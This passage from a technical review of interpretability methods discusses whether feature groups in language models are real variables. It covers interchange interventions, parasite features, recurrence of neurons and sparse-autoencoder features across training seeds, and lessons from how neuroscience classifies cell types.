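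The result is limited to the dictionaries, variables and models in the benchmark, which covers sparse autoencoders but not the transcoders that most attribution graphs use. Some of the models also can't do the tasks. GPT-2 Small, for example, solves none of the addition problems, so it has no working addition mechanism to find. Still, the finding puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats a set of features as a variable because its label is clear.

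In a competition on the same benchmark later in 2025, methods that use nonlinear functions to locate variables improved scores substantially (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). It is uncertain whether these methods find more of the model's real variables or merely fit the test better, because a sufficiently flexible method can pass the test on any network.

### Alignments that can fit anything

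In 2025, Denis Sutter and three co-authors proved that researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if the learned map may be any reversible function. This is possible because a model's activations usually contain enough information to reconstruct the input. A flexible map can therefore compute the variable itself and produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so a match may reflect the map's computation rather than the network's.

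Models appear to store some information nonlinearly, so the obvious remedy of allowing only simple maps, such as rotations, would miss that information. Sutter and colleagues don't recommend giving up flexible maps, but they ask researchers to check separately whether the model uses the pathway they find.

This objection applies less to a supernode that an analyst has fixed in advance. Swapping its members' activations involves no learned map, and using a weighted total read from the graph gives the analyst little freedom to fit the result. Trying many groups, combinations or strengths and reporting the best restores some of that freedom.

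### Activations outside their normal range

Another objection is that an intervention can put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Mueller and colleagues prefer interchange interventions partly because each replaced component gets a value it would have on some input. However, that value may never occur together with the base prompt's other activations.

Makelov and colleagues described a serious case in 2024. One direction distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. A second, dormant direction doesn't vary between inputs but would change the output if activated. A swap along a direction halfway between the two uses the difference in the first to activate the second. The swap succeeds, although the model's normal computation uses neither direction in this way.

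Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a swap isn't misleading merely because part of its direction has no effect downstream. A model can write a real variable in a direction that only partly overlaps with the one that later layers read. In 2025, Grant and colleagues distinguished harmless and harmful departures from normal activations. Harmless departures stay in parts of the space that don't affect later layers, while harmful ones activate pathways the model wasn't using.

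This problem also affects tests that hold the total fixed. Suppose the members with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) always have equal activations on real text. Each target then receives three times that activation, so one number describes the group perfectly on every real prompt. The group fails the test only under an artificial change, such as raising one member and lowering the other. This failure shows that the description can't predict the effects of steering the members separately, but it doesn't refute the description as an account of the model's ordinary behaviour. Comparing real prompts with similar totals but different mixes avoids the problem, where such prompts exist.

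### Parasite features

Keeping activations in their normal range isn't a complete safeguard. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a false variable that connects two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and one that steers the output. Neither direction has to be dormant.

An invented model with two coordinates shows how this works. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing in the choice of verb depends on it. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model uses a plural verb when it is positive. "Man" is therefore (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. The best it can do is a direction at 45 degrees, which moves "man" to (0, 0), exactly on the boundary between "is" and "are". A map that can also stretch the space may read along **p** and write along a different direction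 **q**, as long as **p** · **q** = 1:

**h**_new = **h**_base + [**p** · (**h**_source − **h**_base)] **q**

With **p** = (1, 0) and **q** = (1, 1), swapping "woman" into "man" gives (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural, so gender seems to control the verb's number. "Women" would produce the same state, so checking for abnormal activations would not reveal the problem.

Sutter and colleagues obtained this result in a real model, Pythia-1B. They trained an alignment for the false rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. A rotation combined with a small two-dimensional linear map controlled the verb strongly in many layers, while a rotation alone had a weaker effect. They also prove that such a linear map exists whenever the two directions separate inputs and outputs clearly enough, even if the directions are at right angles. A version of the proof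 with stricter conditions covers rotations.

Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation of English, but the carry variable is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, yet rotations couldn't find a carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map appeared to find one. Three checks suggest that it was a parasite:

- Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left an average of 99.12%. If units digits are equally common, 45% of additions need a carry, so losing a real carry variable should do far more damage. Other parts of the model may have compensated, however.
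- When the researchers moved activations across the subspace, the direction that separated problems with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For real agreement between subject and verb, prompts lay in the region that produces their own answer.
- The same signal could also add or subtract amounts other than 10, which a carry has no reason to do.

None of this rules out a carry variable in Llama, because the model might store one nonlinearly. Llama might also not need one, since a model that adds angles on a hundred-step clock, as Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, gets the tens digit without a separate carry.

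Supernodes are partly protected if a researcher replaces each member with its own value from the source. A member that distinguishes the prompts but has no effect still has no effect, and a member that steers the output but doesn't differ between the prompts stays the same, so the swap can't transfer the difference from one to the other. The problem can still arise within a single feature, because an SAE feature has one vector for reading and another for writing, like **p** and **q**. Sutter and colleagues suggest that an SAE could combine unrelated reading and writing directions in one feature, although they didn't test this. Swapping the activations of real neurons avoids the problem, since the model itself determines what a neuron reads and writes.

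### Groups that need several numbers

A group that fails the rank-one test may still be a single variable with several dimensions, such as the position on a weekday circle or the count of characters in a line. The coordinates inside such a block are partly arbitrary, because two dictionaries can represent the same plane with different axes. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) show in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that if each concept depends on one block, any reversible change of coordinates within the blocks preserves the causal meaning of interventions on whole blocks. Moving the coordinates to new positions also preserves it, provided the researcher tracks which block stands for which concept. Every other reversible change breaks at least one possible description built on those blocks.

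Their example of a harmful change of coordinates uses two on/off variables, x₁ and x₂, each standing for one concept. The new coordinates are y₁, which is on when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is on, and y₂, which equals x₂. Turning x₁ off now requires copying y₂ into y₁ instead of setting one coordinate to a fixed value. Reading the first concept also requires both coordinates. The new coordinates keep all the information but no longer store the two concepts separately.

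For a family of features on a curve, the theorem is a reason to swap or steer the whole family together. An intervention on one feature may mean something different in another dictionary, even if the whole family means the same. The theorem assumes the blocks and a perfect match to the concepts, so researchers can't use it to test whether a proposed family is a real block.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried transferring interventions between small autoencoders trained on artificial data. Of ten other networks, four reconstructed the data well enough to include. They translated an edit to a block in the reference network for each of these four, and it had nearly the intended effect. The errors were 0.009 to 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.007 in the reference network. The architecture matched the way they had generated the data, and they used labelled examples to identify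 the blocks, so the experiment doesn't indicate how well the approach would work in a language model.

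## Testing whether groups recur across training runs

A network retrained from a different random start reaches similar abilities with different weights. A group of neurons or features that appears in both networks is unlikely to be the analyst's invention, but it may reflect the networks' shared training data more than anything the computation requires. A group that doesn't recur could still be real, because the second network may have solved the same problem another way. Retraining only the dictionary tests the narrower question of whether the dictionary's divisions are arbitrary.

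### Matching neurons between networks

Neurons have no fixed order across training runs, so researchers have to match them by behaviour. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random starts, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They ran the same images through two of them and paired the neurons whose activations were most strongly correlated. The share of neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first layer and 92% in the fourth.

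Two networks might also divide the same material among different numbers of neurons. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an unrelated partner. To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that favoured using few. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons gave a prediction error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty and about 0.5 under the strongest penalties. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the individual neurons that span them. But the evidence comes from the first two layers. In deeper layers, where single neurons matched worst, the predictions were poor even without the penalty.

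*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) formally defines when two groups of neurons match. Each neuron's activations on a set of inputs form a vector. Two groups match exactly if every vector in either group is a weighted sum of the vectors in the other, so the next layer could get the same information from either group.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues ran the best-known test on language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, the numbers that set each model's random start. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens of text.

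A high correlation isn't enough, because the best of many thousands of candidates will look fairly good by chance. The researchers therefore replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them and looked for the best match again. These mixtures contain much the same information, but no single mixture has any special role in the model. A neuron's excess correlation is

average over the other models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture)

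The table works this out for an invented neuron in model a.

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Best random mixture | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one qualifies. A neuron with averages of 0.65 and 0.30 would not, because a random mixture matches it fairly well, leaving an excess of only 0.35.

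In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal. Most neurons had similar best correlations in all four comparison models, so a match in one usually meant a match in the others.

Like any count of single neurons, these percentages miss jobs that another model spreads over several neurons.

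### Families and roles

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. After inspecting many of them by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a label explains, such as "this token contains a digit". They describe six main families:

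- **Unigram neurons** respond to one word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers.
- **Alphabet neurons**, a subclass of these, respond to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that start with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters have one.
- **Previous-token neurons** respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma.
- **Position neurons** respond to how far into the text a token is.
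- **Syntax neurons** respond to grammatical properties such as negation or plurals.
- **Semantic neurons** respond to topics or contexts, such as places in Japan or medical writing.

The researchers drew these family boundaries themselves, and the recurrence test doesn't check them. Each neuron had already passed the test individually, so any group of universal neurons would recur, even an arbitrary group such as the neurons with odd index numbers. The families also depend on which tests the researchers thought to run. They found most of the previous-token neurons only after noticing one example and repeating the unigram tests with the labels shifted by one token.

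Testing the families would mean classifying all the neurons in each model separately and checking whether the same families appear, with similar sizes and clear gaps between them. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to this test with functional roles, which they identified from the weights. For each neuron, they calculated how its output vector changes the logit of every token. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and barely affects the rest, while a suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering those of tokens that don't.

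In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons replaced them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. This is better evidence than the activation families, because the researchers measured every neuron in each model without first selecting those that matched. It supports the view that neuron roles recur at similar depths across models, but it doesn't establish sharp boundaries between the roles.

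Suppression neurons are most active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than either would alone. Lindsey and colleagues later proposed a similar explanation for the feature that suppresses "Austin" in the Dallas graph.

Two other roles, entropy neurons and attention deactivation neurons, have less support from repeated training. An entropy neuron changes the model's confidence while hardly changing the ranking of the possible next tokens. It adds a large vector in a direction that barely affects the logits directly. The model then rescales the whole residual stream, which shrinks everything else in it and brings the logits closer together. Gurnee and colleagues found an entropy neuron and a neuron with the opposite effect in one GPT-2 Medium model, and a similar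 pair in one GPT-2 Small model. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation made the model more confident, so the mechanism may be more complicated. Attention deactivation neurons make an attention head attend to the first token of the text, which contributes little, so the head is effectively switched off.

In 2020, researchers sorted the first 1,056 neurons of the image model InceptionV1 into families. In many families, the neurons detect the same pattern in different orientations or colours. Similar families seemed to appear in other image models, but the researchers did not establish how widely the families recur. They also called their categories ad hoc and suspected that only some were real.

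### When universal neurons appear

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. Universal neurons made up 4.74% of neurons after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. The first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, so the universal neurons could have appeared much earlier. The threshold affects the share more than training time does. At 300,000 steps, the share was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

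More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early-middle layers.

Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. If so, the models would predict almost the same things without about 94% of their MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. A better comparison would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layers and match them by weight size, because universal neurons tend to have large weights. They didn't test families, but suggest ablating whole families as future work.

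### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Training a dictionary adds another source of randomness, because the dictionary has its own random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, retrained dictionaries on the same activations, in the same order, and changed only the seed. They paired features one to one across dictionaries to maximise the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

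Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight.

One feature without a match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description could predict fairly accurately where the feature was active. The feature it was paired with in the second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10, so an analyst using that dictionary might never have thought of such a group.

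Features recur across training runs much more often when the dictionary is small. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports matches for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512 but only 54.5% in one of 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), dictionaries with 15 features, used to classify steps of reasoning, matched at 93.3%. A small dictionary is a coarse grouping, so this is indirect evidence that broad divisions are more stable than fine ones.

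In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them affected predictions less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. Their descriptions tended to mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical functions.

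The training objective also affects recurrence. These dictionaries kept exactly 64 features active per token. When Gerasimov and colleagues instead used the older penalty on activation strength, almost no features were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance rather than 89%. A researcher can therefore raise the recurrence rate by changing the training objective, without learning anything new about the model.

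A control experiment shows that recurrence depends on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of dictionary on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable features largely disappeared. Automatic descriptions still scored well on this random network, as Heap and colleagues had found, so testing for recurrence can reveal a problem that description scores miss.

### Do groups match better than single features?

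The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that broad clusters of meaning may recur more consistently across seeds than single features do.

One is splitting. Suppose the first run has one feature for a topic, and the second run has four features that activate in its place on separate tokens, each accounting for a quarter of its squared activation. Each of the four has a cosine similarity of √0.25, or 0.5, with the first feature's activations, so none passes a matching threshold of 0.7. The sum of their activations matches the first feature's perfectly.

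The other is rotation. If the first run has features along the three axes of a space, the second might instead have

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Every similarity between the two sets is 0.67 or −0.33, so again nothing matches. Both sets span the same space, but that doesn't guarantee they are equivalent dictionaries. Rebuilding (1, 0, 0) from the second set would require strengths of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Because activations can't be negative, the closest possible reconstruction has a squared error of 0.11.

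Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of rotation. The main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features captured the unstable features of a second dictionary nearly as well as the second dictionary's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked almost as well in others, with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable.

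They then reproduced the effect with artificial data. Of 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 had independent directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 recurred almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Similar planes still appeared across dictionaries more often than expected by chance.

In GPT-2, however, the shared region is large. The unstable features effectively spread over about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions (59% to 65%). Even a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of a random vector's squared length. The result is evidence for a common region of activation space, but it is far from showing that a six-feature supernode would recur.

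Ablation experiments are less encouraging for groups. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model, then separately removed its match from another dictionary. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half of the first effect. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

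Li also tried replacing the match with up to eight features from the second dictionary. In the most favourable setting, this raised successes only from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560. A weighted sum of all the second dictionary's features reached 1,852. If splitting were the main reason features fail to match, combining several should have helped more.

This is consistent with the shared subspace. Features can span the same directions but be active on different inputs, and then no fixed combination of them will reproduce one particular feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity in direction and similarity in activation are independent. Even in dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly, two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together. A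 whole group might still recur even if its members don't, but Li replaced only one feature at a time and didn't remove matching groups from both dictionaries.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared groups across different models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used keywords to collect features for concepts such as emotions in each model, paired the features by activation, and measured how similarly the paired features were arranged after allowing for rotation and stretching. A score of 1 means the arrangements line up perfectly. The table gives results for one pair of layers in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and one in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B.

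| Concept | Pythia, matched | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma, matched | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma (p = 0.07), where the group had only 21 features. The groups also scored higher than random feature sets of the same size.

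This is fairly good evidence that related features have similar arrangements in different models. It isn't evidence that the groups recur, because Lan and colleagues used the same keywords to choose the members in both models. They also kept only pairs of features whose most activating tokens shared a keyword, and when they compared whole dictionaries, their filters typically kept about 20% of pairs. The scores are therefore for the features that match best, and don't establish that groups recur more often than single features.

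### A procedure for testing groups

These studies suggest a stricter test for a set of supernodes or automatically formed clusters:

1. **Form the groups separately in each run.** Use the same written procedure, and don't let the labels from the first run influence the second. Retrain the model as well as the dictionary if the claim is about what models learn in general.
2. **Match the parts.** Compare activations on the same text as well as directions, and allow one feature to match several. Suvorikova and colleagues do this by dividing each feature's share of the dictionary's total squared activation among similar features in the other dictionary.
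3. **Compare whole groups.** With the same method, a researcher can calculate how much of one group's share goes to a particular group in the other run. If a "Texas" group has 2% of the total and 1.6 percentage points go to the other run's "Texas" group, the result is 0.8. Suvorikova and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, but these cover only the choice of documents. Estimating the variation between training runs requires more runs.
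4. **Set a baseline.** Compare the result with random groups of the same sizes, made from features that recur equally often. Otherwise, a group could pass merely because its members are stable. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much agreement the text and the method produce by themselves.
5. **Remove the matching groups.** Ablate each whole group in its own run and compare the effects on the output.

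The baseline matters even when every feature has a match. Suppose two runs share 100 features, and we sort each run's features into ten groups of ten. Each grouping puts 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs together. If the groupings were unrelated, about 41 pairs would be together in both runs by chance. Finding 300 such pairs would be good evidence that the group boundaries recur. Finding 45 would be close to chance, which would suggest that the features recur but the boundaries don't.

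## How neuroscience decides whether neurons fall into types

Neuroscientists have sorted brain cells into types for more than a century, and they still disagree about the boundaries between types. Unlike researchers who group features, they can measure one cell in several quite different ways. They can also test a method on the retina, where types are well established, before applying it to the cortex, where they are disputed. This section uses "cell" for a biological neuron to avoid confusion with the neurons of an artificial network.

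### Several kinds of evidence

Early anatomists classified cells by shape. Researchers later added electrical and chemical properties, and they now rely mainly on gene expression, meaning how actively a cell uses each of its genes (Mao and Staiger, 2024, *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification*). They can also trace which other cells a neuron connects to and, in sensory areas, record which stimuli it responds to.

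A clustering program will divide any data into groups, so tidy groups in gene expression alone could come from the program. If the cells in each group also have the same shape, the match is harder to attribute to the program, because it used only gene expression. For example, the mouse retina's bipolar cells pass on signals from the light receptors. Gene expression, recordings of activity and electron microscopy divide these cells into the same 15 types almost perfectly, according to the 2020 proposal *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types*.

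Agreement between measurements shows that the differences between neurons are real, but not that the neurons form separate groups. Children's height and shoe size are closely correlated, yet neither divides children into types. Discrete types also require gaps between groups in the measured values.

Different measurements can also group neurons differently. *Pyramidal cell types and circuit organization of the mouse insular cortex* (2026) found that some types matched closely across measurements, but one type defined by shape could have several electrical profiles. This may be because chemicals such as dopamine shift a cell's electrical behaviour, so some of the profiles may be temporary states.

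### The whole mouse brain

In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) measured gene expression in about 7 million mouse brain cells and kept the 4 million with good data. They sorted these into a hierarchy of 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. All but 117 of the clusters consist of neurons.

They formed the clusters first and then grouped them by similarity. They chose to measure similarity using the genes for transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off, because these genes best separated the clusters across the whole brain. They later moved a small fraction of the clusters after closer inspection. The upper levels therefore depend partly on the team's choices.

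Yao and colleagues repeatedly held out a fifth of the cells and had a classifier assign them to groups. Its median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. The groups are therefore reproducible, but coarse divisions of a continuum can also give high accuracy. Suppose cells are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that cuts the line in half puts 96% of the cells on the correct side, even though there is no gap at the cut. With ten equal segments, its accuracy is 65%.

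The team also measured 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells in thin slices of brain, which preserve each cell's position, and found that the types tend to occupy particular regions. This is independent evidence for the types because the clustering used only gene expression, though the team considered location when it finalised the hierarchy.

### Types in the retina

Some of the best-established types are found among the retinal ganglion cells, which carry all of the eye's output to the brain. Baden, Berens and colleagues (2016) explain in *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse* that each type tiles the surface of the retina. Tiling is a strict test of a proposed group. If the group mixes two types, its cells will cover the same area twice, and if it contains only half of a type, they will leave holes. Cells of the same type should also share their responses, shape,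 connections and genetic markers.

Anatomists had estimated that mice have 15 to 20 types of retinal ganglion cell. Baden and colleagues clustered more than 11,000 cells by their responses and found more than 30 types, including all the known ones. Genetic and anatomical checks supported the result. Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022, *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*) sorted 1,859 cells into 42 types by their responses to light. They used the shape or gene expression of some of these cells to align the classifications based on response, shape and gene expression. Even in the retina, the number of types has changed as methods have improved.

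Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2002), in *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, gave a precise definition of a good classification. If cells fall into types, knowing a cell's type should predict its response almost as well as knowing exactly which cell it is. For a set of classes C, this means

I(response; C) ≈ I(response; cell)

with far fewer classes than cells. I is the information, in bits, that a response gives about the class or the cell, averaged over the stimuli. Their program starts with each cell in a class of its own and repeatedly merges the two classes whose merger loses the least information. For two cells, it measures the loss as

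D = H(the two cells' responses pooled) − average H of each cell's responses

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a response is. Suppose that, at one moment in a film, cell A always fires, cell B fires 80% of the time and cell C never fires. Merging A with B loses 0.11 bits, while merging A with C loses a full bit, so the program merges A with B first.

The team showed a salamander retina the same 20 seconds of flickering light 100 times and recorded 21 ganglion cells. By traditional criteria, 19 of them belong to one type, the fast OFF cells, which respond quickly when the light dims. The program recovered the traditional types and divided these 19 cells into at least five subclasses, but the subclasses had no sharp boundaries.

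Schneidman and colleagues then split each cell's recordings into two halves of 50 repeats and clustered the halves as if they were 42 cells. With one exception, each half merged first with the other half from the same cell. Every cell was therefore distinguishable from the others, and an average of three spikes (electrical pulses) was enough to tell two cells apart in over 80% of pairs.

This doesn't refute the traditional types, because members of one type can differ slightly, and enough data will reveal almost any difference. The split-half test shows only that the differences are reliable. The distances between cells ranged continuously from small to large, which is better evidence against sharp subclasses.

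Some researchers avoid the word "type" when they have only one kind of evidence. *Structured Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Receptive Fields in Salamander Retinal Ganglion Cells* (2026) divides 155 cells into three groups by the time course of their responses, and calls the groups "phenotypes" because clustering alone doesn't validate a cell type.

### Continuous variation in the motor cortex

In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) used a technique called Patch-seq to take several measurements from each cell. They attached a fine glass tube to the living cell, recorded how it fired, filled it with a stain that reveals its shape, and drew out its RNA. They matched 1,227 cells to 77 types that a parallel study had defined by gene expression.

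The broad families of types mostly had distinct electrical behaviour and shapes, but the boundaries between types within a family often disappeared. Types with similar gene expression also had similar electrical behaviour, with a correlation of 0.60 across 200 pairs of types, and properties often changed gradually from one type to the next. Some types were exceptions, such as the chandelier cells, which had distinct gene expression and varied little in their electrical behaviour.

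Scala and colleagues also measured how much the cells of each genetic type varied electrically. For comparison, they clustered the cells by their electrical measurements, which gives groups with close to the least possible variation. Many of the genetic types varied much more than these groups. Some excess was inevitable, because the genetic types weren't formed to minimise electrical variation. But the variation had a pattern that random error wouldn't produce. In one type, the cells whose gene expression was closest to a neighbouring type were also more like that neighbour electrically.

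Neurons in this classification fall into a few large, separate families, but the types within a family are often sections of a continuum. Genes and electrical behaviour agree at both levels, so their agreement alone would not have revealed this difference between families and types. A hierarchy of features could likewise have real divisions at the top and arbitrary ones below, so each level needs its own test.

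### Building clusters into a model of the visual cortex

When a program finds no clear clusters, either the cells have none or the program is too weak to find them. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (June 2025), Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by building a preference for clusters into a model's training.

They trained an artificial network to predict how each cell responds to images or films. The cells share most of the network, but each has its own list of weights, which serves as a description of its function. After a period of ordinary training, they added a second term to the loss:

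total loss = prediction loss + β × clustering loss

The clustering loss pushes each cell's cluster probabilities to favour the most likely clusters more strongly. With two clusters of equal size, a cell with probabilities of 70% and 30% gets a target of 84% and 16%. The cell's weights therefore move towards the cluster they already resemble most, and β sets how strongly. If real types exist, this should improve the predictions or make separate training runs group the cells more consistently.

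The team measured agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the number of pairs that both runs group together with the number expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. In the earlier example, the two groupings share 300 of their 450 pairs and chance would give about 41, so the index is (300 − 41)/(450 − 41), or 0.63.

The index was 0.96 for marmoset retinal ganglion cells, whose types are known, and the clusters matched those types almost perfectly. The method even separated a type with only five cells in the recording.

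The researchers then applied it to the primary visual cortex of seven mice, using 5 to 60 clusters. Agreement between runs was twice as high as when clustering an ordinary model, and at moderate values of β the predictions were no worse. Agreement should peak at the true number of types, because too few clusters force different types together and too many split a type in ways that can vary from run to run. But there was no clear peak, and Nellen and colleagues conclude that this part of the mouse brain probably lacks discrete functional types.

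Larger values of β made the clusters look more distinct in plots, but predictions became worse and agreement stopped improving. This suggests that training was erasing real differences between cells. Someone who saw only the plots, or only the doubled agreement, might have concluded that the method had found types.

The retina experiment makes the negative result more convincing because it shows that the method can find types where they exist. But the labelled marmoset cells came from only a few types, while estimates for the mouse visual cortex range from 20 to 50. A fairer test of the method's power would use cells from dozens of known types.

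### Which tasks need several populations

A population of neurons can carry separate signals without containing separate types of cell. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, review recordings from the premotor cortex of animals categorising vibrations. Signals about category and timing occupied different directions of the population's activity, yet the individual cells formed a continuum. Bayones and colleagues caution that two-dimensional maps of cells can make separate groups look continuous, so a finding of a continuum needs checking with several map settings.

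Theory suggests that some computations need distinct groups of neurons. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2021) studied artificial networks whose units feed back into one another and whose joint activity can be described by a few variables, in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*. If all the units belong to one population, meaning their weights follow a single statistical distribution, the network's possible behaviour is strongly limited. With enough populations, a network with the same number of variables can approximate any behaviour over time.

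In 2022, the same five researchers asked which tasks need several populations. They trained recurrent networks on tasks from neuroscience and treated each unit as a point, with its weights as coordinates. They then fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to the points and tested a new network made of units drawn from it. This network kept the original's overall correlations among weights but had no division into groups.

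The networks could still perform several tasks after this replacement, but they could perform two others only when the new units came from at least two clouds. In one, a cue indicates which of two signals determines the correct answer, and in the other, the network has to report whether two stimuli match. In the networks that solved these tasks, an input changes how strongly one population responds. This alters how the variables influence one another, so the network can respond differently to the same signal in different contexts. Networks given more variables still needed several populations for the cue task.

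Bayones and colleagues cite this work to illustrate that one shared population can carry separate signals. That is accurate for some tasks, but they leave out the tasks that needed several populations.

Drawing new units tests whether a division into groups matters for the computation, which a clustering score can't do. But it doesn't give a fixed number of groups for each task. With different training settings, one network solved the cue task using three populations, and a fourth set of units wasn't involved. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* that ordinary training produces one of a vast number of networks that could do the task.

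The populations also don't need gaps between them. Two clouds can have the same centre and differ only in how the weights correlate, which leaves many units where the clouds overlap. A silhouette score could then be low even though the network needs both populations.

### Applying the tests to network features

Researchers could run a split-half test on features without retraining anything. For example, they could use ADAG to group features on half of the questions about state capitals, then repeat the grouping on the other half. If the "Texas" features group together in only one half, the grouping depends on the particular questions. Both halves would have to cover the same states, since a "Texas" group can't appear without questions about Texas.

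Clustering scores also need to be compared with scores for data that have no clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line and a program cuts the line in half, the average silhouette score is 0.63, although there is no gap. Data without clusters usually score much lower when they have many dimensions, so ADAG's score of 0.19 can't be judged against 0.63. A suitable comparison would run the same program on artificial profiles that have the same averages and correlations as the real ones but no groups.

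Replacing all of a layer's neurons with new ones drawn from a single cloud would be a poor test of whether a language model's neurons form types. The layer probably stores many specific associations that the new neurons would lose, so the model would fail either way. The method is better suited to small networks with simple tasks.

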